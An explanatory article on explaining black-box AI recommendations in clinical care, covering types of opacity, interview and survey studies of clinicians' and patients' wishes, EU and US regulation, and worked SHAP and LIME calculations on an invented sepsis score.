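# Explaining black-box AI recommendations in clinical care

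## What an AI recommendation is and why it is opaque

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a risk, a diagnosis or a treatment suggestion for a particular patient. A growing number of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the AI models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to explain this process, or at least provide a usable substitute for an explanation. Medicine has a practical need for this because a doctor who reads that a patient has a 72% risk of a dangerous infection has to decide whether to start treatment, and with only the number, she has nothing to compare with what she sees at the bedside.

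Such systems work on data that hospitals already collect, such as vital signs, laboratory results, medication lists and scans. Some respond only when a clinician asks, while others raise alerts unprompted. *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with German health-care experts, lists diagnosis, outcome prediction, treatment planning, prescribing and image interpretation among the uses. The experts wanted recommendations they could trace.

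### Written rules and learned models

One imaginary example of this software is a sepsis score. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it can kill quickly. The score takes a patient's vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure) and laboratory values such as lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and returns a risk between 0 and 1. Another imaginary example is a chest X-ray classifier. It takes the image as a grid of brightness values (50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels) and returns a probability for each of several findings, such as 0.91 for pneumonia.

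Real products only partly resemble these two. TriVerity, a test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2025, helps emergency departments sort patients with suspected sepsis. Unlike the imaginary score, which uses vital signs, it analyses RNA from a blood sample, according to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*. First Read, from the company Aidoc, analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that the FDA had designated it a breakthrough device, a status that brings priority review but does not itself permit sale.

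The older way to build a sepsis alert is to write explicit if-then rules. Giebel and colleagues call such systems knowledge-based. A rule might warn the doctor if a patient's temperature is above 38 °C, heart rate is above 90 beats a minute and lactate is above 2 millimoles per litre. Somebody chose each cut-off and can defend it, and the rule itself explains why the alarm went off. But the rule is rigid, so a patient with a lactate of 1.9 sets off no alarm, however ill she looks.

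A learned model starts from past cases. In supervised learning, the most relevant kind here, the developer collects the records of many thousands of earlier patients and labels which of them had sepsis. No one enters a cut-off for lactate. The model begins as a formula with arbitrary numbers in it, called parameters. A training program runs the formula on a batch of patients, measures how far the predicted risks are from the labels (the "loss"), adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats.

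The result can still be perfectly easy to follow. Suppose the formula has only two inputs and training ends with these values, which are made up for illustration:

```
z    = -8.7 + 0.04 × heart rate + 1.2 × lactate
risk = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

A patient with a heart rate of 118 and a lactate of 4.1 gets z = 0.94 and a risk of 0.72. A patient with a heart rate of 80 and a lactate of 1.0 gets z = −4.3 and a risk of about 0.01. The z values differ by 5.24, with lactate contributing 3.72 and heart rate 1.52. Anyone with a calculator can work out that lactate accounts for most of the difference, so a model learned from data is not necessarily a black box.

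Developers often prefer a larger model, because a formula like this one cannot interpret a fast heart rate differently in a patient with a fever and in a patient who has just walked back from the bathroom. A neural network can do this. It passes the inputs through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. A modest network with 20 inputs and two layers of 100 units has 12,301 parameters, and image classifiers commonly have millions.

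A learned model depends on the patients whose data it was trained on. A medical product consultant told Giebel and colleagues about developers who train a model on half of a 100,000-patient data set and get good results on the other half, but different results on patients from outside that group. Developers also have to choose the score at which the system sounds an alert. Raising this threshold reduces the false alarms that take up staff time, but the system then misses more patients who have sepsis.

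### Two kinds of opacity

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks, following Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen. Training opacity means that experts who inspect the network cannot say, in general, how the training data produced its parameters. In the case of the sepsis score, the developer cannot say which of the old patient records made the network respond to lactate as it does. Inference opacity means that experts who inspect the network cannot say, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input, so neither the doctor nor the developer can say why this patient scored 0.72.

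Training opacity arises because training is extremely sensitive to detail. Hatherley and colleagues point out that tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the cases, can lead to a different final model. In the training loop described above, how much a patient record changes the parameters depends on the network's error for that patient at that moment. That error depends on every earlier record and on the arbitrary starting numbers. If a developer trains two networks on identical data from different starting numbers, the same records will influence them differently. The two-input formula mostly avoids this problem because its loss has a single lowest point, and training moves toward that point from any start.

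Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to the number of parameters, which exceeds what human short-term memory can hold. Even the modest sepsis network exceeds that limit. Its lactate value goes to all 100 units of the first layer, and each of those feeds all 100 units of the next, so 10,000 separate paths lead from lactate to the final score. A unit whose sum is negative passes on zero, so which paths contribute to the score depends on the patient's other values. No single number in the network corresponds to the 1.2 in the formula. Some models other than neural networks have the same problem. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that a doctor can read in a minute, but a random forest, which Hatherley and colleagues count among the black boxes, combines the results of too many such trees for anyone to keep in mind.

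A manufacturer could reduce the opacity, but not eliminate it, by publishing the model's parameters. Hatherley and colleagues mention deliberate concealment and lack of technical training as further causes of opacity, and publication would remove the concealment. Outside researchers could run the model on their own patients and look for errors. They could also recompute the 0.72 exactly, since the file contains every multiplication, which is probably what Søgaard means by "in a sense, DNNs [deep neural networks] are not opaque at all."

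Publishing the network's weights would not remove either kind of opacity, because both definitions concern experts who already have the network and still cannot explain it. Training opacity would remain because a list of several million weights does not record the patients who shaped them. Adding the training data would not help much, since the influence of each case depended on the state of the network at the time. Inference opacity would remain because a doctor with the full list would have the complete calculation but no summary of it that she could check against the patient. In the X-ray classifier, the weights multiply brightness values and combinations of brightness values, none of which has a clinical name.

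There is some debate about how deep the problem goes. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) examines five common properties of these networks and argues that each of two kinds of opacity stems from only one of them. If that is right, opacity has more specific causes than the phrase "black box" suggests, and a remedy for one kind may not help with the other. The on-screen explanations that clinicians see nearly all address inference.

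### What counts as an explanation

An explanation can be *local*, covering one output, or *global*, describing how the model behaves across patients. A local explanation might be that a patient's sepsis score is high mainly because of her lactate. As an example of a global explanation, Hatherley and colleagues give the partial dependence plot, which for the sepsis score would be a curve showing how the predicted risk changes, on average, as lactate rises. The two kinds of explanation can differ without either being wrong. Lactate may be the most important input overall but contribute almost nothing to the score of a patient whose lactate is normal.

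Explanations also differ in where they come from. A *post hoc* explanation comes from a separate calculation, run afterwards on a model whose own calculation people cannot follow. For the X-ray classifier, this is typically a heat map, a colour overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the output. For the sepsis score, it is more often a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the result. Clinicians tend to call the inputs with the largest shares the decisive parameters. A *readable* model, such as the two-input sepsis formula, needs no separate explanation because people can follow its calculation directly. The research literature calls such models "inherently interpretable".

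A post hoc explanation has to be judged separately from the model it describes. *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation matches what the model actually computed. If the sepsis network raised a score because of low blood pressure but the screen shows lactate as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the score is correct. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a clinician. A heat map that highlights a cloudy patch in the lower left lung looks plausible to a radiologist who suspects pneumonia there, even if the classifier actually responded to a marker that one hospital's X-ray machine prints in the corner of its images. Clinicians can judge plausibility by eye, but to judge faithfulness they would need to know what the model computed, and they don't have that information.

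Post hoc explanations may never be completely faithful to the model. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. They answer that an approximation can still be useful, much as doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons do not reproduce their actual thinking. This is a sound objection, but it doesn't establish how close an approximation has to be before a clinician can safely act on it, which should be measured for each method.

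Finally, some models change while they are in use and others do not. A *locked* model keeps its parameters fixed, so the sepsis score gives the same patient values the same risk in March as in October. A *self-learning* system keeps changing its parameters as new data come in, so the same values might give 0.72 in March and 0.55 in October, and an explanation of the earlier version may no longer be accurate. Changes in the hospital can still affect a locked model. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or begins to admit sicker patients, the locked classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, which researchers call dataset shift.

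### How common these systems are

The best public count of medical devices that use AI comes from the United States, where the FDA lists those it has authorised. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of changes to its device pages, shows an update to the list on 4 September 2026. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,614 devices on the list. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices (76%), and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. Mesko found none that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

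It is not settled why radiology leads so clearly. Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist who analysed the list, suggests it is because the specialty already had digital images, common file standards and systems that carry scans to the person who reads them. He offers this explanation in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from his own company, but his study did not test it. Most authorised devices are closer to the X-ray classifier than to the sepsis score, but by no means all of them suggest a diagnosis. Some only measure structures in an image or help to plan a procedure.

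The total is a rough guide to how much AI is in clinical use, and could be too low or too high. The FDA said in 2023 that its list is not exhaustive, and the list leaves out software that falls outside device regulation. Authorised devices are also not necessarily in use. Hatherley and colleagues describe clinical adoption as still "nascent", although they add that use has grown exponentially since 2018. Europe has no comparable figure because, as Giebel and colleagues found, the European device database cannot be filtered for AI.

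A place on the list also doesn't show that a device helps patients. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and journals for every device cleared by early December 2025. He could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

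## Who asks for explanations and what the law requires

Clinicians, patients and lawmakers ask for medical AI to be "transparent", but they often mean different things. A surgeon may want to know why the software suggests cutting at a certain spot, while a patient may only want to know whether her doctor used software. The most specific requests appear in the German interview study by Giebel and colleagues.

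### What the German experts asked for

The researchers held 15 video interviews between June and August 2023. Two of these were with pairs of experts, so 17 people took part. They included developers, care professionals, medical product consultants and quality managers, but only one patient representative and one physician representative, who spoke for intensive care. The researchers published the results in two papers in 2025, one on the problems the experts saw and one on the improvements they suggested.

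The problems paper counts 309 statements. The largest group, 102 statements (33%), was about the people who use the systems. The experts worried about lack of time, poor training and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Another 59 were about data. The black-box problem was one of six topics in the technology group, which had only 46 statements (15%), so opacity was a fairly small part of these experts' worries.

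Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, in *Improving AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems and Their Integration Into Care*, then sorted 227 statements about improvements. Four of the requests concern explanation:

- Systems should name the decisive parameters behind a recommendation.
- Systems could show heat maps, which would give "at least clues" about where a recommendation comes from.
- The reasons should be clear enough to expose errors. A representative of care professionals wanted a justification "so clear and comprehensible that I can perhaps also understand mistakes" in the chain of decisions.
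- Self-learning systems should stop evolving once they are no longer comprehensible.

The paper reports the last request in a single sentence, without identifying who made it, how many interviewees made it, or how to tell when a system has become incomprehensible. The request may have come from one person. At least one interviewee, the patient representative, also seems to have thought that all medical AI keeps learning during use. They called for regular independent checks because "AI means a self-learning system", which is not true of a locked model.

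An interview study like this can show that a demand exists and who makes it, but not how common it is. The percentages count statements, so an expert who returned to a topic several times may have added to its total each time. The researchers found about half of their interviewees through their own contacts, and they doubt that they heard everything each professional group had to say. The interviews also can't show whether the suggestions would work. Giebel and colleagues mention decisive parameters as an obvious remedy for a lack of transparency, but they didn't test a system that displays them.

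Most of the experts said that clinicians must always question the system, but one medical product consultant expected that clinicians would eventually follow some recommendations without checking them, once validation had shown they were reliable enough.

### Proof of benefit or a check on every output

Funer et al. (2024) report the same disagreement as their main finding in *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding in the use of artificial intelligence*. In June and July 2021, they interviewed 15 German medical students in their fourth or fifth year, for about 56 minutes each. The students discussed two imaginary systems, one that guides a surgeon's incisions in the abdomen and an app that predicts the course of chronic kidney disease and helps plan treatment.

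All the students wanted scientific proof that a system benefits patients before anyone uses it. They disagreed about what a doctor needs beyond that, and Funer et al. call the two positions "the one relying" and "the one controlling".

On one view, a doctor who relies on an AI system needs to know its benefits and risks, and that a competent body has reviewed the evidence, but not how the system reaches its results. One student said, "I'm not so incredibly interested in how this system comes to the benefit". On this view, mistakes are part of medicine, and the doctor should choose whatever causes the fewest. If the system harms a patient anyway, she is not to blame, as long as the evidence supported using it and she told the patient about the risks.

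A doctor who controls the system also wants the proof of benefit, but she thinks it is her job to catch the errors that remain. To do this, she needs to know something about machine learning, the data behind the model and how the model reached this particular recommendation. One student wanted the surgical system to mark the structures it had recognised before it proposed a cut, so that the surgeon could see if it had mistaken one structure for another. Another student thought a doctor who blindly trusts the machine commits malpractice.

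The main question is whether a doctor's checking prevents more errors than it causes. When a system is usually better than the doctor, a doctor who overrules it will sometimes protect a patient from a bad recommendation and sometimes reject a good one. Funer et al. acknowledge that checking could lead to more errors overall. The students argued from their idea of a doctor's role and had no data on how often checking prevents or causes errors. Whether a doctor needs to understand a system to be justified in using it is also partly a philosophical question.

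Six of the students clearly fit the controlling type and only two the relying type, while the others combined the two or fell in between. These counts are weak evidence about the profession because the students were 15 volunteers from one hospital. They had also spent only a few months in full-time hospital practice, although the researchers saw this as an advantage because everyday constraints had not yet weakened their ideals.

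A larger survey suggests that many practising doctors would agree with the controlling type. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues surveyed 200 German anaesthesiologists and 200 internists for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024). More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to understand and retrace how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Those who cared more about this tended to be less willing to accept the system, but the correlation was weak (−0.14).

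However, the doctors in the survey read about an unusual kind of software, a program that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted, and many feared that it would dehumanise the decision. A doctor might well insist on reasons for such a prediction but accept a sepsis score without any. Benzinger and colleagues also recruited from an online panel, which probably attracted doctors who are comfortable with technology.

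Doctors may not want an explanation for every AI recommendation. The interviewees in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* mainly wanted to understand the AI's reasoning when it differed from their own assessment. If that is typical, a system that explains every output would often give explanations doctors don't want, and busy clinicians might stop reading them and miss the ones they do.

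### Information about the model as a whole

Some clinicians are more interested in the model's background than in the reasons for a single output. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024. They asked what clinicians should know about a system and then showed them three existing formats for describing one: a Model Card, which developers write mainly for other developers; Model Facts, a short leaflet for clinicians; and a TRIPOD-AI report, based on a checklist for scientific papers about prediction models.

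Most participants wanted to know which patients the model had learned from, so that they could compare those patients with their own. One clinician said that if a cancer model had been trained only on patients at stage N1 (limited spread to nearby lymph nodes), they would want to know whether it still worked for a patient at stage N2. Participants also asked how many patients were in the training data, where they came from and whom the developers had left out.

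The clinicians wanted performance figures they could use in practice. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be a bad choice if it has the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms. The AI experts suggested also showing an uncertainty band, so that clinicians could recognise unusual patients for whom the model might be unreliable.

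Participants also wanted specific warnings about when not to use a system, but disagreed about how to deliver them. Some AI experts wanted the software to block its use for patients outside the intended group. Some clinicians objected that a fit 72-year-old may be healthier than a frail patient in her sixties, and that a doctor should decide whether the model applies.

Almost none of this requires knowing how the model reaches its output. A manufacturer could publish the training population, the error rates and the limits of use for a model that no one can interpret. The clinicians' preference for this kind of information may be weaker than the study suggests, because all three formats described whole models and none showed a heat map or a list of decisive parameters. Still, Mingels and colleagues describe a case in which such information would have been more useful than an explanation of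 the output. Dutch developers built a tool called INFLUENCE to estimate the risk that breast cancer returns after curative treatment. Other researchers applied it to decisions about the initial treatment, where it gave inadequate recommendations. A list of decisive parameters could have been perfectly faithful to the model and still not have revealed that the tool was built for a different purpose.

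### What patients would give up for an explanation

Survey respondents can say they want an explanation without giving up anything for it. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, therefore asked people to weigh explanations against accuracy. In February 2019 they held two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, where ordinary people heard expert witnesses and discussed a policy question before voting. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, and met for five days.

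The jurors considered four situations in which a computer makes a decision about a person. For each they chose among three systems. One explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one beat the expert but gave no explanation. The two juries together voted as follows:

| Situation | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
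|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical situations, 86% and 92% of the jurors chose the most accurate system. They argued that accuracy saves lives and avoids wasted kidneys, and that patients don't usually get an explanation of a stroke diagnosis today. One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, when "you just need to know that you won". In the job and criminal justice situations, more jurors wanted explanations because people could use them to improve their chances or to challenge an unfair decision.

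Jurors who voted for accuracy did not necessarily dismiss explanations. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 still considered it very or fairly important that the individual receive an explanation. Some jurors worried that doctors would depend too much on a system that gives no reasons, and some asked who would be responsible for a fatal error.

The result depends on the options the jurors were given. Van der Veer and colleagues picked accuracy levels that made the options clearly different, without claiming that real systems perform like this. They note that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case there is no need to trade accuracy for an explanation. The witnesses may also have influenced the vote. In the medical situations, the jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other two they heard from people who would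 use the system, such as recruiters.

In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Haggenmüller and colleagues found that dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy, 26.6% to 20.6%. They used a conjoint survey, in which people choose repeatedly between invented systems and researchers calculate how much each feature affects the choices. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% to 16.0%. In addition, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions.

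The two findings are compatible. In a conjoint survey, a feature's weight depends on how much it varies among the options, so accuracy counts for little if all the hypothetical systems are fairly accurate. The jurors could have a full explanation only if they accepted diagnoses worse than an expert's, and they had five days to consider the choice. Someone could reasonably want an explanation from an accurate system but refuse one if it meant more deaths.

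The largest patient survey is *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), with 13,806 participants in 43 countries. Of these, 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care, and 71.4% preferred a hospital or practice that uses it. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a study of Romanian adults, describes this survey as showing a marked preference for AI that is explainable and supervised by a doctor. Patients evidently like explanations, but the juries suggest that many would give them up for a large enough gain in accuracy.

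### Five purposes of transparency

The people in these studies wanted transparency for at least five purposes, and information that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Catching errors requires the reasons for a single output, in enough detail to compare with the patient. If a sepsis score is high because the laboratory assigned someone else's lactate value to the patient, a doctor who sees "lactate" at the top of the list of reasons may notice the mix-up. She is less likely to notice an error if the lactate value is correct but the model gives it too much weight, because she doesn't know what the right weight would be.

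A hospital choosing a sepsis score needs trial results and a description of the training patients, but it does not need explanations of individual scores. When a doctor at the bedside disagrees with a score, the reasons for it may help her decide whether the score or her own judgment is right.

**Detecting bias.** Some jurors feared that a kidney-matching system would favour relatively healthy people. Sicker patients rarely receive a donor kidney, so there are few data on how they fare with one. An explanation of one patient's result can't show who is missing from the data. To find out, someone has to examine the training population and compare the system's errors across patient groups. An explanation can help detect bias in other ways, for instance by showing that a model uses a patient's postcode.

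**Informing patients.** Patients may want less technical detail than doctors assume, or a different kind. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a European survey of people with life-threatening heart disease, measured patients' wish for transparency by asking whether they wanted to know if and how an algorithm was involved in their treatment. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), found that clinicians were unsure whether patients would want the AI explained. One clinician said of explanations in general that "nine times out of ten, it just gives them more anxiety".

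The experts who spoke to Giebel and colleagues disagreed about liability. Some wanted the law to state that responsibility for diagnosis and treatment stays with the doctor. Another argued that doctors should not be liable for recommendations they cannot verify because the system is a black box. An explanation could therefore increase a doctor's legal risk, since a court might ask why she overlooked an error that was visible on her screen. To settle such a case, the court would also need a record of which model version she used and what it displayed.

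### European law

None of the main rules in the European Union (EU) or the United States requires a heat map or an attribution score. Lawmakers have mostly described what people should be able to do with the information and left the method to the manufacturer. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews EU and international documents on AI for medical images and concludes that the framework "allows a wide range of compliant technical measures that vary in effectiveness".

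The central EU law is the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. The EU's medical device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the sepsis score and the X-ray classifier would both be high-risk.

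Article 13 sets out what the manufacturer must tell the hospital. The system has to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe known risks. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people and information about the training data. This is close to what the Dutch clinicians asked for. The duty to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs holds only "where applicable", so a manufacturer could arguably comply without explaining individual outputs, as long as clinicians can interpret them in some other way.

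Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. The article mentions available interpretation tools, which could include heat maps, but only as an example of what to take into account.

Under Article 86, someone who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree. Parchmann and colleagues describe this broadly as a right of people who receive decisions based on an AI output, but the article covers only systems for uses on a separate list in the Act's Annex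 III. That list includes software for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public health services, but not diagnostic software in general. A patient could therefore use Article 86 if a triage system ranked her too low in the emergency department, but normally not if a classifier misread her X-ray.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones these high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for the uses listed in Annex III move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Until the duties apply, the medical device rules still require a clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale, but not an explanation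 of individual outputs.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer apply directly to these devices, and the Commission would have to introduce similar requirements through the device rules.

Data protection law creates a separate duty to explain. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions a right to an explanation only in its non-binding preamble, because lawmakers removed it from the binding articles. But Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means.

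The case, C-203/22, concerned a credit check, not medical care. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found that she could not afford it. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. If the company that ran the check claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

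The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. For the two-input sepsis formula, a hospital could tell the patient with a heart rate of 118 and a risk of 0.72 that a lactate of 2.0 instead of 4.1 would have given a risk of 0.17. It could do the same for a black box by running it again with the new value. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a specific method, and it involves no heat map or attribution score.

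The ruling will rarely apply to clinical recommendations, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and in most hospitals a doctor makes the decision. It is less clear whether the ruling applies if the doctor always follows the software. In an earlier case about credit scores, C-634/21, the same court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A patient might use this argument against a hospital whose doctors routinely adopt a score without checking it, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

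### United States law

In the United States, makers of clinical decision support software can avoid medical device regulation partly by explaining the software's recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that meets certain conditions does not count as a medical device and needs no FDA authorisation. It must support health professionals with recommendations based on medical information, and it must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must also let professionals "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

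The FDA explains this test in its guidance on clinical decision support software, last revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data they built it on and how they validated it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant information and point out anything missing or unexpected, such as an absent laboratory value. A list of decisive parameters might help meet these recommendations, but would probably not satisfy the FDA on its own, because it does not describe the training data or the validation.

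The 2026 revision also made it easier for some software to avoid regulation. The FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer the doctor several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The X-ray classifier could not qualify for this exemption, however good its explanations, because it analyses images. The sepsis score would probably not qualify either, because the FDA's 2022 guidance lists software that raises an alarm for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis among its examples of medical devices. Both would need FDA authorisation, but authorisation does not require a system to pass the independent-review test, so a manufacturer can legally sell an authorised black box.

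## Naming the inputs that decided a recommendation

The German experts asked that a system name the decisive parameters behind a recommendation, but an input can be decisive in at least four senses. It may have contributed the most to the result, or changing it may affect the result the most. It may be necessary, meaning that the system would have recommended something else if the input had a different value. Or it may be sufficient, alone or with a few other inputs, meaning that the recommendation stays the same whatever else is in the record. Each sense has its own method, and the methods can identify different inputs for the same patient.

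Suppose a sepsis score uses only three findings: raised lactate (L), fever (T) and low blood pressure (B). The hospital has set the alert to sound at a risk of 30%, and a patient with all three findings scores 46%. The other figures, also invented, are as follows:

| Findings | Average risk if only these are known | Risk if the patient has these and lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
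| T | 14% | 10% |
| B | 16% | 7% |
| L | 20% | 11% |
| T and B | 20% | 11% |
| L and T | 26% | 19% |
| L and B | 40% | 38% |
| L, T and B | 46% | 46% |

To calculate the middle column, the software keeps the listed findings fixed, fills in the other inputs from a group of comparison patients, and averages the model's output. When no findings are listed, the result is the group's average risk, 10%. The two columns are consistent if a quarter of the comparison patients have each finding, independently of the other two.

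For this patient, the four senses give these answers:

| Sense of "decisive" | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed most to the rise from 10% to 46% | SHAP | Lactate, with 18 of the 36 points |
| Moves the risk most when it changes | LIME | Lactate (35 points), then blood pressure (27) |
| Necessary for the alert | Counterfactual explanation | Lactate, and also blood pressure |
| Sufficient for the alert | Abductive explanation | Lactate and blood pressure together |

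Fever contributed 5 points, but the alert would have sounded without it. A screen that ranks inputs by contribution would still list fever among the reasons.

### SHAP: dividing the risk into shares

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017. In their version, the inputs are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk.

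Imagine revealing the three findings to the model one at a time. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first, 12 if it comes after fever, 24 if it comes after blood pressure and 26 if it comes last. Because its effect depends on the order, Shapley's rule averages over all possible orders:

```
share of i = sum over all sets S of inputs without i:

    |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
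```

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the average risk when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. The shares are:

```
L:  10/3 + 12/6 + 24/6 + 26/3 = 18
T:   4/3 +  6/6 +  4/6 +  6/3 =  5
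B:   6/3 + 20/6 +  6/6 + 20/3 = 13
```

The SHAP shares add up to 36 points, exactly the rise from 10% to 46%. This property, called completeness or efficiency, is a large part of SHAP's appeal because it leaves no part of the risk unexplained and puts all the shares on the same scale.

The list does not show how inputs interact. Lactate alone adds 10 points of risk and low blood pressure alone adds 6, but together they add 30. SHAP divides the extra 14 points equally between them, so a doctor who reads "lactate 17, blood pressure 13" cannot tell that much of the risk came from the combination.

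For a model with n inputs, an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for each input, which is 4 in this example but 524,288 with 20 inputs. Most software therefore estimates the shares from a sample. The structure of models built from decision trees, however, allows a faster exact calculation. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* used this method to explain predictions of complications during operations.

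*Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* uses SHAP plots to show which inputs moved its model's output toward death and which toward survival in children with sepsis. The researchers warn that SHAP values are not causal or protective effects. A drug that doctors give only to the sickest children could account for much of the predicted risk even if it saves lives.

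### LIME: fitting a simple formula around one patient

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) replaces the black box with a simple formula that is meant to hold only for patients very similar to this one. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It works in five steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for instance one without the fever and one with neither fever nor raised lactate.
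2. It runs every copy through the black box and records the risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real patient.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the recorded risks. Copies with larger weights count for more.
5. It displays the numbers in that formula as the explanation.

In *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes*, the fourth step is written as choosing the formula g that minimises

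```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)
```

where L measures how far g is from the black box f on the altered copies, π holds the weights of the copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the formula short.

For the sepsis patient, suppose only the copies with a single change count. Removing the raised lactate lowers the risk from 46% to 11%, so lactate gets 35 points. Blood pressure gets 27 and fever 8. If all eight combinations count equally, the scores drop to about 20, 14 and 6. The ranking is the same, but the developer's choice of how far the "neighbourhood" extends cuts lactate's score by almost half. There is no correct width, because widening the neighbourhood shifts what the scores describe from small changes to average behaviour.

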